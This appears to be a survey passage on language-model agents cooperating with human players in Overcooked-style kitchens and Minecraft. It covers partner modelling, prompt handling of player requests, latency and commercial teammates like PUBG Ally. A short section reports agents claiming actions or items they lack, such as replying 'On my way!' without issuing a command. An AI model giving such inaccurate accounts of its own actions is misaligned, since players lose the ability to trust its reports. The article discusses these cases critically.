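For three updates, the agent had rated rice as its partner's most probable skill, at 0.75. Under that estimate, the partner's turn had a probability of 0.02, below the threshold of 0.04. The agent therefore stops washing plates, and the language model chooses again, now with a 91% estimated probability that the partner is heading for the sink. Boiling the rice would be a good choice.

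The rule can miss a subtler change. If the turn had a probability of 0.10 under "boiling rice", the new belief would be 0.33 for rice and 0.67 for plates. The agent would correctly consider plates more likely, but it wouldn't interrupt itself because 0.10 is above the threshold. At the next step, the program would compare the partner's movements with "washing plates" and find that they fit, so both cooks would go on washing plates until the agent's skill ended.

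Another problem is that Goel and colleagues describe the test as a test of the newest action, but their printed formula multiplies the probabilities of all the recent actions. Ten ordinary steps with a probability of 0.7 each would give 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, which counts as a contradiction. The agent rarely interrupts itself, so this can't happen often in practice, perhaps because the controller's steps are more predictable than in this example.

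### The belief-action gap

Goel and colleagues call the failure to use a correct estimate the belief-action gap. They measure it at the points where the agent chooses or continues a skill:

gap = decisions with a correct estimate but an unsuitable skill / all decisions with a correct estimate

The tests used three layouts: Open, Ring and Forced Coordination. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for BayesBeliefAgent and the second is for an agent labelled ProAgent.

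| Layout | Correct estimates of the partner's skill | Belief-action gap | Both cooks using the same skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.20 / 0.41 | 0.15 / 0.30 |
| Ring | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.28 / 0.38 | 0.23 / 0.30 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.47 | 0.37 / 0.41 |

In the Open kitchen, the two agents recognised what the partner was doing equally well, but BayesBeliefAgent chose an unsuitable job half as often, so a better partner model can't explain the difference.

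The comparison agent is probably mislabeled, though. The gaps between the two agents are identical to those Goel and colleagues report between BayesBeliefAgent and a version that can't interrupt itself, and the caption of their detailed table names that version. If the label is wrong, the nearly equal accuracy would be expected, because both agents use the same calculation. The result would be a cleaner test of interruption, but it wouldn't be evidence about ProAgent.

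The measure also depends on a fixed list of which jobs go together. If the partner is boiling rice, the agent may prepare the filling, handle the plates or assemble a burrito. Serving isn't on the list, so an agent that delivers a finished burrito while its partner boils rice adds to the gap, even though the team needs the delivery. Two cooks who both boil rice also count as a failure, even if there are orders for both portions. Comparing agents is still informative because the same list applies to all of them, but a gap of 0.20 doesn't mean that a fifth of the decisions were mistakes.

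Goel and colleagues tested seven combinations of layout and partner group, counting Forced Coordination as one. Interruption reliably narrowed the gap in five of them but reliably raised the score in only two, both in the Open kitchen, by 343 and 310 points.

### Two interruptions instead of a hundred

An agent could also just replan all the time. Goel and colleagues compared their rule with three simpler ones, all using the same language model and belief. One replanned every ten steps, one whenever the partner finished a skill or was holding something relevant, and one whenever a second language model advised it. These are the results in the Open kitchen with partners that had preferences about plates:

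| What triggers replanning | Score | Replans per game |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction (BayesBeliefAgent) | 1,533 | 2 |
| Every ten steps | 1,490 | 43 |
| Finished skill or relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |
| Advice from a language model | 1,480 | 119 |

The scores are practically the same, since they vary by about 400 points between games. In six of the nine combinations of layout and partners, at least one simple rule scored higher than BayesBeliefAgent, usually by a small margin. The advantage of the contradiction test is that it saves model calls, which cost money and delay the agent.

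With the plate partners in the Open kitchen, the belief-action gap fell from 0.43 to 0.17 with an average of only two interruptions per game. A game lasts 2,400 steps and a skill at most about 30, so the agent makes at least 80 decisions, and it is hard to see how so few interruptions could change so much. One well-timed switch might keep the cooks out of each other's way for a long time, but the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

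The settings may also suit this kitchen unusually well. Goel and colleagues varied the threshold, the required confidence and the waiting time, and their chosen values performed best every time. But they tested this only on the combination in the table, which is also where the agent got its highest score.

### Trained partners are still stronger

The partners in these tests were 12 programs trained by reinforcement learning to favor or avoid particular jobs. Some preferences concerned plates, others chopping and boiling, and others fetching ingredients. Goel and colleagues tested the language models alongside two reinforcement-learning agents, GAMMA and TALENTS. GAMMA had trained with a wide variety of artificial partners. TALENTS had learned to sort partners into types, and it estimates its partner's type during a game.

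| Layout and partners' preferences | ProAgent, GPT-4o | BayesBeliefAgent, GPT-4o | BayesBeliefAgent, GPT-5.2 | GAMMA | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plates | 732 | 1,533 | 1,485 | 1,189 | 1,212 |
| Open, cooking | 388 | 337 | 395 | 360 | 398 |
| Open, ingredients | 549 | 1,420 | 1,360 | 692 | 1,101 |
| Ring, plates | 313 | 663 | 705 | 1,124 | 1,019 |
| Ring, cooking | 161 | 231 | 285 | 649 | 935 |
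| Ring, ingredients | 271 | 506 | 470 | 864 | 1,237 |
| Forced, plates | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 | 53 |
| Forced, cooking | 0 | 9 | 9 | 64 | 34 |
| Forced, ingredients | 9 | 18 | 45 | 54 | 38 |

BayesBeliefAgent usually beat ProAgent, often by a factor of two. But in seven of the nine rows, at least one trained agent beat both versions of BayesBeliefAgent, though in one row by only three points. In the Ring kitchen, the best trained agent scored between 1.6 and 3.3 times as much as the better version of BayesBeliefAgent.

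In Forced Coordination, all the language-model agents scored close to zero. Knowing what the partner is doing helps little there if the agent can't plan its own half of a shared dish. The trained agents did better but still scored very little.

Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 hardly helped. ProAgent did worse in two rows of the results table, slightly better in four and the same in three, and BayesBeliefAgent didn't improve consistently either. GPT-5.2 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so we can't tell from these results what a current model could do.

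The ranking also depends on the partner. In a separate test with four kinds of AI partner, ProAgent and BayesBeliefAgent scored about the same in the Open kitchen, averaging 1,044 and 1,067 points. In the Ring kitchen, they averaged 399 and 1,034. A strong partner can evidently compensate for many of an agent's weaknesses. Both agents scored more than 1,900 in the Open kitchen when paired with TALENTS, while two copies of TALENTS scored 1,391.

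None of the partners were people. Goel and colleagues mention studying people who change strategy during a game as future work, although the system is meant for that situation.

### Partners that are watching too

A person also forms an impression of the agent and adjusts to it. If both players keep giving way, they can end up like two people in a corridor who step aside in the same direction. Biswas and colleagues trained agents for this situation in stages, starting with simple programs that each made one fixed salad. The next agents learned to adapt to those programs, and the final agent learned by playing with those adaptive agents.

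The agents in the middle stage learned to wait until their partner's choice was clear. The final agent's training partners tended to wait, so it learned to go first and committed to a salad before its partner in 80% of games. When it didn't know which salads the partner could make, it picked up one ingredient and held it. If the partner could use that ingredient, the partner fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 steps otherwise, so the response gave the final agent some evidence of what the partner could make.

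ProAgent lacks this kind of partner model. It guesses from what the partner happens to do, while the trained agent acts to learn about its partner. This difference may help explain why GPT-6.1, which Biswas and colleagues ran inside ProAgent, did so much worse than the trained agent when partners could make only some of the salads.

The way an agent trains matters as much as the amount of training. Agents that learned together succeeded in every game with each other but in only 19% of games with partners from other training runs, because they had developed habits that new partners couldn't follow.

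### Training a language model to keep track of its partner

Keeping track of a partner is harder in Minecraft, where a teammate can disappear behind a hill. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that separately estimates where an unseen partner is and what it is likely to do.

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, from October 2026, applies a similar idea to language models. Each agent uses Qwen3-4B, a small open model, together with a small network that keeps a running memory. At every turn, the network does the following:

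(context, new memory, predicted facts, predicted partner action) = f(current information, old memory)

The current information includes only what the agent has seen and what its teammate has told it. The language model receives the context along with its usual prompt. During training, the network has to predict hidden facts, such as which pillars can safely support a bridge, and whether the teammate will move, gather, send a message or do nothing. After each practice game, the training program corrects the predictions using the complete record of the game, including what the agent couldn't see. During play, the agent needs only the context and the memory.

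The researchers tested this on two four-turn Minecraft tasks. In the first, two agents gather resources on a small map, where one agent can collect only wood and the other only stone and iron. In the second, they build a bridge from opposite sides of a gap, and some of the pillars are dangerous.

| Version | Gathering | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0% | 0% |
| Trained without the network | 78.4% | 80.6% |
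| With partner prediction only | 83.7% | 89.3% |
| With fact prediction only | 88.9% | 84.8% |
| With both | 92.8% | 94.4% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, but the network added about 14 percentage points on both tasks. Predicting the partner helped more with the bridge, where the agents have to meet in the middle, while predicting facts helped more with gathering, where they have to remember where things are.

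The tests were small, with seven maps for gathering and only three for the bridge, and the bridge results varied by about ten points between training runs. The agents could also exchange messages, so they didn't have to rely only on watching each other. Most importantly for mixed teams, the two agents trained together, so each may have partly learned the habits of one particular teammate. Nobody has checked how well what they learned would predict a person's actions.

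## How a player's instructions and the dialogue history enter the prompt

A player can ask an agent to do a particular job, which leaves the agent less to guess. But the request affects what the agent does only if the program puts it into the prompt. An agent that seems to ignore a player may never have received the request, or may have received it along with older requests that contradict it.

### Four routes from the player to the model

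A player can affect the prompt through the items they carry, the changes they make to the game world, the instructions they give, and what they said earlier. MindAgent, the central planner from 2023, uses all four.

| What the player does | What the model receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carries items | The player's inventory, as part of the game state | The player has one raw beef |
| Acts | The changed state, or an action that code has inferred from the change | The furnace now contains the beef |
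| Speaks or types | The words, as an instruction | "Steve, hunt a pig" |
| Has spoken before | Earlier messages, as dialogue history | "I'll do the beef" |

In the Minecraft version, the state lists the blocks and creatures near each agent, the contents of the furnace and chest, and what each agent and any human player is carrying. It has no separate entry for the player's position, so the model can probably locate the player only when an agent is close enough to list them among the nearby creatures. This makes an instruction like "bring it here" harder to act on than "put it in the chest".

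In the playable version of CuisineWorld, code also infers the player's last action from its effects. If the player was holding rice and the pot now contains rice, the player must have put it there.

Gong and colleagues connected Minecraft to Azure speech-to-text, a Microsoft service that transcribes what the player says. The prompt then has two additional parts, one for the player's instructions and one for the dialogue history. Keeping them separate makes sense because the model should act on a new instruction but use old messages mainly to interpret that instruction.

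People can also play in virtual reality, where they move and gesture with their own bodies, but both of the added prompt parts consist of words. If a player points at a pot and says "that one", the model receives only the words "that one", unless other code works out where the player was pointing.

Gong and colleagues present the voice and VR versions as demonstrations. Their tests of individual prompt parts didn't cover the player's instructions or the dialogue history, and their Minecraft score measures how well GPT-4 directed its two agents. The 2023 paper is therefore evidence that a central planner can take a player's speech as input, but it doesn't report how often the agents did what the player asked.

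### The slots in MINDcraft's prompt

MINDcraft gives each agent its own prompt, and White and colleagues published the template. The program fills in these slots, in this order:

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| Name and task goal | Who the agent is and what the team has to make |
| Task inventory | The items provided for the task |
| Rules of behaviour | Fixed text, for example to be brief and not to refuse requests |
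| Summarised memory | A short summary of earlier events |
| Status | The agent's location, health and hunger, and the time of day |
| Inventory | What the agent is carrying now |
| Commands | A description of each command and query |
| Examples | Sample exchanges that resemble the current conversation |
| Conversation | Recent messages, commands and results from the game |

Unlike MindAgent's prompt, this template has no slot for a player's instructions. A player's request is added to the conversation as a message, and as newer messages arrive, it stays in the prompt only if the summary includes it. The task goal, by contrast, is at the top of every prompt. An agent can make a request last longer with the `goal` command, which sets an aim for the agent to keep working toward.

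The template also has no slot for other players' positions or belongings. An agent can run a query that lists nearby players, but none of the 47 commands and queries shows what another player is carrying. If a player says "I've got the beef", a MINDcraft agent can't check the claim, whereas MindAgent's model can check it against the game state.

If no command matches a request, such as one for a mushroom-shaped tower, the agent can use newAction, which sends the model a second prompt to write JavaScript. This prompt also includes the conversation, so the model can work from the player's own words as well as its own earlier description of the job.

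Each entry in the conversation is labelled as game output, an incoming message or the agent's own reply. Messages from people and from other agents both carry the incoming-message label. Each message starts with the sender's name, followed by "FROM OTHER BOT" in brackets if the sender is an agent. Only the name and this marker distinguish a person's order from another agent's suggestion. The rules for the cooking tasks forbid the agent to write the marker itself or pretend to be someone else, but they don't specify whether a person's request takes priority over an agent's.

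An agent with nothing to add can stay silent by replying with a single tab character. This can leave a message containing only the tab in its teammate's conversation, and several of the published transcripts include such empty messages.

When White and colleagues removed the sample exchanges, Llama 70B's success rate on crafting tasks fell to 12%, the same as when they removed the summary. For a model of that generation, knowing which words to use with which command is evidently a large part of the task.

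### A request for a pig, and then for a chicken

This invented example uses the game state and commands of MindAgent's Minecraft version. GPT-4 directs two agents, Alex and Steve. A player who has some raw beef wants beef and pork for dinner and asks Steve to hunt a pig. Two turns later, the player asks for a change.

| Part of the prompt | First request | Two turns later |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put one cooked beef and one cooked pork chop in the chest | The same |
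| Alex | Carrying coal | Carrying nothing |
| Steve | Carrying nothing; a pig and a chicken nearby | The same |
| Furnace | Empty | Coal and raw beef |
| Player's inventory | One raw beef | Empty |
| Player's instruction | "I've got the beef. Steve, can you hunt a pig?" | "Actually, make it a chicken." |
| Dialogue history | Empty | The request for a pig, the reply to it, and "The beef's in the furnace" |

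For the first request, the state shows that the player has the beef, so nobody needs to look for a cow. The player has also named the agent and the animal. A good reply from the model contains two commands, `killMob(Steve, pig)` and `putFuelFurnace(Alex, coal)`. The program finds them in the text, checks that they are possible and has the two characters carry them out.

The player would probably like an answer too. None of MindAgent's seven Minecraft commands is for talking, so an answer such as "Steve's going for the pig" has to be ordinary text next to the commands. The program must separate this text from the commands, show or speak it, and add it to the dialogue history.

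The second request, "Actually, make it a chicken", is harder to understand because it doesn't specify what the chicken should replace. The player most likely wants a chicken instead of the pig, since Steve hasn't caught a pig yet and the beef is already in the furnace. In many conversations, though, "it" would mean the beef, because the player mentioned that last. The model needs both the history and the state to produce the correct command, killMob(Steve, chicken).

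The goal at the top of the prompt is still to get a pork chop. Unless the program changes this goal, or a rule gives priority to the player's latest request, the model may send Steve for the chicken and then for the pig.

Another problem arises at the next decision, when the player has said nothing new. Both requests are in the history, and only their order shows that the second replaced the first. If the program keeps just the last message or two, the request for a pig may disappear while "make it a chicken" remains, and the prompt no longer shows what "it" was. A designer could avoid both problems by keeping a short list of current requests, here "one chicken, instead of the pig", and updating it whenever the player speaks. That probably takes an extra model call per message, and the model can make mistakes in the list too, but the player could at least see the list and correct it.

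A player may change their mind while Steve, the agent, is still chasing a pig for them. In the Minecraft system by Li and colleagues, the planning prompt includes recent chat and the action in progress, and the model can interrupt that action. In a program that waits for each command to finish, Steve kills the pig before the model receives the new message. The player then has a pork chop they no longer want, and whether Steve should cook it depends on why they changed their mind.

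### Requests that disappear

A prompt can't hold an unlimited dialogue history. The simplest solution is to include only the latest messages, but agents can fill that space quickly. Li and colleagues' agents post a chat message after every planning step. If a team of three did this every five seconds, it would produce 36 messages a minute, and a prompt with room for 20 messages would cover only the last 33 seconds. If a player had said "leave the pigs alone" a minute ago, that instruction would be missing from the prompt for the next decision. A separate slot for the player's instructions, like the one in MindAgent, prevents the agents' messages from pushing them out.

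A summary covers a longer period but can contain mistakes, which the model then receives at every decision. This seems to have happened in the MINDcraft game where Andy asked Jill for the sugar cane that Bob had. Andy's published summary lists the sugar cane and an egg as things to get from Jill.

In another game, Jill's summary wrongly listed a brown mushroom among the things she was carrying. She tried to make mushroom stew, but the attempt failed because she didn't have the ingredients. She then found a brown mushroom, picked it up and made the stew, so the mistake delayed her by only a few steps.

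The error message helped Jill because the game records which mushrooms a character has, but it has no record of what a player wants. If a summary shortens "cook some meat, but leave the pigs alone" to "cook some meat", no error message will appear when Steve kills a pig. It therefore seems safer to keep a player's instructions word for word and summarise everything else, since a person gives far fewer instructions than a game produces events.

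### Requests that stay too long

An old request can also do harm if it stays in the prompt. Out-of-date or redundant messages were the most common type of faulty message in *AgentWorld*, where all the senders were agents. A person's requests go out of date just as easily, and people seldom cancel requests that no longer matter to them.

Some commands make this worse because they have no natural end. In MINDcraft, `followPlayer` makes the agent follow someone until something stops it, and `stay` can keep it in one place indefinitely. A player who says "follow me" usually means until they reach their destination, but the command contains only a name and a distance, so the agent keeps following even if the player has started building a house and wants help.

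MINDcraft has a command that clears the whole chat history, which removes outdated requests along with any that still apply. A program could instead give each request its own end condition. "Hunt a pig" could expire when the agent has a pork chop, and "follow me" when the player has stood still for a while. Code can check the first condition exactly, but the second is a guess about what the player wants.

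### Which pig, and whose orders

Players leave details out of their requests. "Get some wood" doesn't specify the kind of wood, the amount or how far to go for it. The GPT-4o-based Minecraft agent in *MineNPC-Task* (2026) treats a request as a form with blanks, such as which type of tool to use or how wide an area to search. It shows the player a plan with a handful of subtasks and asks a question only if a necessary blank is still empty. Eight experienced players tried the agent in live games.

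Asking only about empty blanks keeps the agent from becoming tiresome, and the plan lets the player object before the agent acts. But these questions can't reveal a blank that the agent has filled in wrongly. "Hunt the pig" seems complete because it names an animal, but the player may have meant the pig outside the fence rather than the one in the pen.

Even a model that understood which pig the player meant might be unable to attack it. MindAgent's killMob takes only the type of animal, and MINDcraft's attack command targets the nearest creature of the given type. The agent would have to walk to the right pig first, and that pig would still have to be the nearest one when the agent attacked. Places are easier to specify, because a MINDcraft agent can save its current location under a name. If a player says "this is the farm" and the agent saves the location, "go back to the farm" will still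 work after the original message has left the prompt.

With two human players, the agent may also get conflicting instructions. Suppose one player asks Steve to hunt a pig, and the other, who wants to breed the pigs, tells Steve to leave them alone. MINDcraft's template includes an instruction not to refuse requests, which doesn't help when the agent can't satisfy both players. If Steve always follows the latest instruction, it may run back and forth between the pen and the furnace while the players disagree. Always following the first one would keep the players from correcting a mistake. Steve could ask the players to decide, as a considerate teammate probably would, but when the kitchen is busy, a dish order might expire before they answer.

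A fixed rule in code, such as giving the host of the game the final say, would at least be predictable. The names on the messages make such a rule possible. Neither Gong and colleagues nor White and colleagues report tests with several people giving orders, so it is unclear how the models would handle this without a rule.

### Saying yes without doing anything

A language model can easily write "On my way!" without adding a command, and its character then doesn't move. This looks like a broken promise to the player. The message also enters the dialogue history, and the model may later treat it as a sign that the job is under way.

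Under MINDcraft's rules, the agent should not pretend to act. For example, instead of replying "Sure, I've stopped", it should say that it will stop and include the stop command in the same message. The future tense is accurate because the game hasn't carried out the command yet when the model writes the reply.

In the published transcripts, agents still get confused about what has happened. In one game, Andy and Jill had to craft a carrot on a stick. Andy wrote that he was giving Jill a carrot and included the command to do it. Jill thanked him and checked her inventory, which contained a plank and some string but no carrot, yet she then wrote that she had one. Her first attempt to craft the item failed because she was missing ingredients. The next time she checked her inventory, it contained both the carrot and a fishing rod.

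The form of the messages probably contributed to this. Andy's message to Jill included the text of his command but not its result, so it didn't show whether he had delivered the carrot or only tried to. The command reports whether the other player received the item, but only to the giver. In a game about a bookshelf, for instance, Andy learned that Jill never got the four planks he had dropped for her. The recipient has to find out from the inventory. One line of code could fix this by adding "you have received one carrot" to the recipient's prompt when the carrot arrives.

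One of the sample exchanges in the template also contains an error. The agent has ten oak logs and its partner, philips, has ten stones, but the agent gives philips the stones that philips already has, and philips thanks it. A model that imitates this exchange would learn to hand over things it doesn't have and to give thanks for things it hasn't received. The samples greatly improved results overall, so this one may have done little damage, but nobody has tested a corrected version.

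An agent's own account of what it did can be wrong, so a test of whether it obeys a player should check what happened in the game. *MineNPC-Task* judges success only on evidence from the game, such as changes in the agent's inventory, equipment and position, the blocks and creatures nearby, and the recent chat, which is the only one of these an agent can produce by talking.

### Ubisoft's Teammates

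Game companies have also started to build voice-driven teammates. In November 2025, Ubisoft (2025) presented Teammates, a research project built as a short, playable first-person shooter. The player belongs to a resistance group and has to get through an enemy base to find out what happened to five missing members of the team.

Three AI characters respond to the player's voice. Pablo and Sofia are squad members who move and fight alongside the player. Jaspar is an assistant without a body who can highlight enemies, explain the story, change the game's settings or pause the game. A request to Jaspar such as "make the text bigger" is much easier to carry out than an order to Sofia, because she has to act among enemies who move and shoot.

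In the opening scene, two enemies are on patrol and the player has no weapon, so the player has to tell Pablo and Sofia by voice where to take cover, whom to attack, and when and how. The scene is a demanding test of the problems described above. An order like "Sofia, take the one on the left when I say so" names an agent, refers to a target by its position and sets a condition for later. The program has to keep the order in the prompt, or somewhere else, until the player gives the signal.

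Ubisoft doesn't explain how the system handles a player's instructions beyond saying that it combines the player's speech with information about the surroundings and the situation. Writers still create the story and the characters' personalities, and the model improvises within those limits. A few hundred people had played Teammates in a closed test by November 2025. Ubisoft says their feedback is shaping the research but gives no results, so it's unclear how often Pablo and Sofia followed an order correctly.

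### PUBG Ally

Krafton, the South Korean company behind the shooting game PUBG: Battlegrounds, ran a public beta test of an AI teammate, PUBG Ally, from June 17 to June 30, 2026. Each player teamed up with one AI character and, according to TechRadar (2026), played against other such pairs. Because each team had only one person and one agent, the system didn't need to determine who was talking to whom or whose order came first.

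The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026), which supplies much of the technology, published an interview with Krafton's Hyunseung Kim and Yujeong Son about how it works:

1. Speech recognition turns the player's words into text.
2. A language model with two billion parameters, small enough to run on the player's own computer, receives the text. It also starts work when something important happens in the game, even if the player is silent.
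3. The model requests the information it needs through what Krafton calls observation tools. There are tools for its own condition, its teammate, nearby items and the fighting. Each one returns a short description in words, such as how many bullets are left in the rifle.
4. The model produces speech, actions or both. A speech synthesiser reads out the words, and a behaviour tree carries out the actions.

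The third step resembles the queries in MINDcraft, but Krafton also instructs the model to treat only the results of its observation tools as facts about the current match. To reinforce this, Krafton trained the small model on demonstrations in which a larger model checked the game again instead of relying on earlier turns. This training should make an agent less likely to repeat Jill's mistake with the carrot. It helps less with a player's wishes, which observation tools can't look up.

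Krafton also narrowed the task by limiting Ally to one map, Sanhok, and one mode. A fixed list separates the items Ally can use from those it can only recognise and those that don't exist in this mode. A player can still ask for something impossible, but the model has learned its limits. Players also use slang, abbreviations and nicknames for places, so the company collected examples of how people talk during matches in English, Korean and Chinese.

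Ally has two kinds of memory for what the player says. Short-term memory holds the player's recent words and recent events in the match. Long-term memory carries over to later matches and includes the player's name, favourite weapons and preferred landing spots, along with a record of earlier games together. After one player asked Ally to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, Ally kept looking for one in later matches without being asked again.

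NVIDIA presents this as a success, and the player seems to have liked it. But Ally remembered the request beyond the match it was made for, which would be a nuisance if the player had wanted the rifle only once, for a challenge or for a friend. Players could easily fix this if they could see and delete what Ally remembers, but the interview doesn't mention such a feature.

Krafton tested Ally more thoroughly than any of the research systems in this section. Automatic tests checked, among other things, whether Ally's words matched its actions. MINDcraft tries to prevent such mismatches with a line in the prompt. Krafton then compared versions of the model in live matches, using surveys and written comments, and refined the chosen versions with feedback from more than a thousand players. Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* also reports many test matches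 at internet cafés.

The published results, however, are a handful of favourable comments chosen by the developers. Some are from players who were pleased that Ally remembered their name or favourite weapon. Kim and Son say that the tests also showed where Ally failed, but they don't describe those failures or give the share of spoken orders that Ally carried out. Krafton must have much of the data needed to calculate that share, since its tests already compare what Ally says with what it does.

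## Acting fast enough to play alongside a person

A player who tells an agent to hunt a chicken instead of a pig expects it to switch within a second or two. Many language models take longer than that to reply, and the game continues in the meantime.

*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a burger kitchen where each step of the game lasts a quarter of a second. If a model takes five seconds to reply, 20 steps go by. According to *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), human players of Overcooked take three or four actions a second, which is close to one per step at this speed. In five seconds, a human partner therefore makes 15 to 20 moves, enough to pick up an onion, carry it across a small kitchen, drop it in the pot and set off for a plate.

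An agent may stand idle while it waits for the model's decision, which may be out of date when it arrives. Routine work can fill the wait, but the agent may still be sent to fetch an onion that its partner has just delivered.

### When the game doesn't wait

Tests that pause the game for each decision remove both problems. Wang and colleagues ran the coin-collecting level of ROAR with and without pauses, giving each of the four characters its own model. Scores range from 0 to 1.

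| Who controls the characters | Typical delay | Game pauses | A step every 250 ms | A step every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, on the researchers' own hardware | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Hand-written program | almost none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

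Gemini was by far the best player when the game waited for it to respond. In live play, it did worse than a small model that replied 16 times as fast, and both did worse than a simple program. Across all levels of the game, Gemini's shooting accuracy fell from 82% to 23% at the fastest speed, because targets had often moved by the time it fired.

These figures exaggerate the problem for most systems in this field, because the models had no skills to call on and had to choose each movement themselves. With a 3.2-second delay and a step every 250 milliseconds, a character controlled by Gemini acted on about one step in 13 and did nothing on the others. If Gemini could have chosen "go to the nearest coin", ordinary code would have kept the character moving. However, the delays would have been longer if Wang and colleagues had not turned off the models' extended reasoning.

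### The Hierarchical Language Agent

One solution is to divide the work between a clever model and a quick one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, did this for a version of Overcooked with soups, deadlines and fires. Their agent uses language models from 2023 and has three layers:

- GPT-3.5, the "Slow Mind", works out what the player's request means, talks to the player and keeps checking whether the job is done.
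- A compressed version of Llama 2 13B, the "Fast Mind", picks one of 21 skills, such as chopping lettuce or serving a soup.
- A script, the "Executor", finds a route and makes the individual moves.

When the player makes a request, the program sends it to both models at once. The small model starts from the player's exact words. As soon as GPT-3.5 produces an interpretation, the program replaces those words in the small model's prompt with it. For example, if the player has asked for chopped tomatoes and then says "one more", the small model may begin with a poor guess and switch to chopping a tomato a moment later.

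The small model also needs help with priorities. The program combines the probability that the model gives each skill with a fixed value for how useful that skill is to the team's score:

score(a) = log P(a) + α · V(a)

P(a) is the model's probability for skill a, V(a) is the skill's fixed value, and α is a weight that is small while a request is open and larger once GPT-3.5 labels it complete. As an invented example, suppose the player has asked for chopped lettuce while a finished soup is waiting. Chopping has a probability of 0.6 and a value of 0.2, while serving has a probability of 0.2 and a value of 1. With α = 0.5, chopping scores −0.41 and serving scores −1.11, so the agent chops the lettuce. With α = 3, the scores are 0.09 and 1.39, so the agent serves the soup.

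Liu and colleagues compared the full agent with versions that lacked one layer. The first column of the table gives the average time the agent took to choose a skill after a request, and the second gives the delay for a single move.

| Version | Request to skill | Single move |
|---|---|---|
| No script; the small model chooses every move | – | 0.71 s |
| Large model only, with script | 4.16 s | 0.61 s |
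| Small model only, with script | 2.30 s | 0.28 s |
| All three layers | 1.07 s | 0.08 s |

The full agent was faster than the version with only the small model, although both used the same small model to choose skills. This is probably because the small model had more to read when it worked alone, including the current orders, the state of the kitchen and all earlier requests. Liu and colleagues describe the speed advantage in single moves as an order of magnitude, but 0.28 seconds is only three and a half times 0.08 seconds.

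The 1.07 seconds also covers only the time the small model takes to pick a skill, which it may do before GPT-3.5 has interpreted the player's message. The time the agent took to carry out a request is a better guide. Liu and colleagues tested ten requests of each of three kinds: exact quantities ("chop 3 lettuce"), hints ("Alice Soup is about to timeout!") and references to something said earlier ("chop 1 more"). A request passed if the agent fulfilled it within a minute in at least three of five attempts.

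| Version | Quantities | Hints | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Small model only | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| All three layers | 100% | 90% | 70% |

The published average times count every failed request as 60 seconds. Excluding failures, the full agent took about 12 to 14 seconds per request, including the time to carry it out, and the large model alone took 27 to 31. The two understood references to earlier requests equally well, so on those requests the small model improved only the agent's speed. The version without a script failed every request.

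GPT-3.5's checks on whether a job was finished also mattered. In another test, the player asked for a particular soup at the start of the game, and the version with only the small model kept cooking it after the order for it had disappeared.

Players could speak or type to the agent, but typing paused the game. Only speech therefore tests whether the agent can take a request while the game is running.

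### DPT-Agent: rules that keep working

DPT-Agent, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, uses no language model in its fast layer. It is named after dual process theory, the idea in psychology that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. The fast layer is a finite-state machine, a set of rules that determine what the agent does in each situation and when it switches tasks. By default, the agent works on the burger order that will expire soonest. Ordinary code then finds the route and makes the moves.

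Meanwhile, a language model does three slower jobs:

1. It reviews the history of the game and writes a short description of the partner's habits and intentions.
2. It reflects on what has gained and lost points, and updates a set of guidelines of under 100 words.
3. It uses the description, the guidelines and the latest events to write a list of urgent tasks as code.

The slow layer changes the fast one through the list. Each entry is either the name of an order or an action with a condition, such as "prepare beef if fewer than three portions are cooked or cooking". When a list arrives, the rules work through it once and return to their default. If the list is empty or hasn't arrived yet, the rules keep running, so the agent never has to wait for the model.

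The conditions also give some protection against outdated decisions, because the program checks each one against the current state of the kitchen when the task comes up. If the partner has cooked plenty of beef in the 30 seconds since the model began reasoning, the agent skips the beef. This works only for changes that the model's conditions cover, and Zhang and colleagues note that weaker models often write code that doesn't run properly.

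In one game, the partner was a program that only prepared beef. By step 78, less than 20 seconds in, the model had detected this and output advice for the agent to handle the lettuce, bread and assembly.

### Long delays and good scores

Zhang and colleagues tested DPT-Agent with 17 language models and three such single-minded partners. One partner prepared beef, one prepared lettuce and one assembled burgers. A burger earned 15 to 25 points, and a missed order lost 10. They compared DPT-Agent with ReAct, a common method in which the model writes a brief thought and then its decision.

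| Model | Delay, ReAct | Delay, DPT-Agent | Score, ReAct | Score, DPT-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 39.0 s | 36.0 s | −43 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 31.3 s | 34.6 s | 21 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 s | 4.9 s | 36 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.9 s | 2.1 s | −7 | 53 |
| Average of all 17 | 10.9 s | 10.1 s | 12 | 47 |

DPT-Agent hardly shortened the delays, but they did much less damage. DeepSeek-R1 took almost 35 seconds per decision, during which 138 steps of the game went by, and still achieved the highest score of any model. (The averages include one model, QwQ-32B, whose published scores are identical to its delays, evidently because of a copying error. One model in 17 can't change the result much.)

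However, the comparison with ReAct probably overstates the language model's contribution. The ReAct prompt tells the model to assign enough tasks to keep the agent busy, and Zhang and colleagues mention giving the ReAct agents the rule-based layer only when describing later trials with human teammates. If the ReAct agents in this comparison had no rules to fall back on, much of the 35-point gap may come from the rules.

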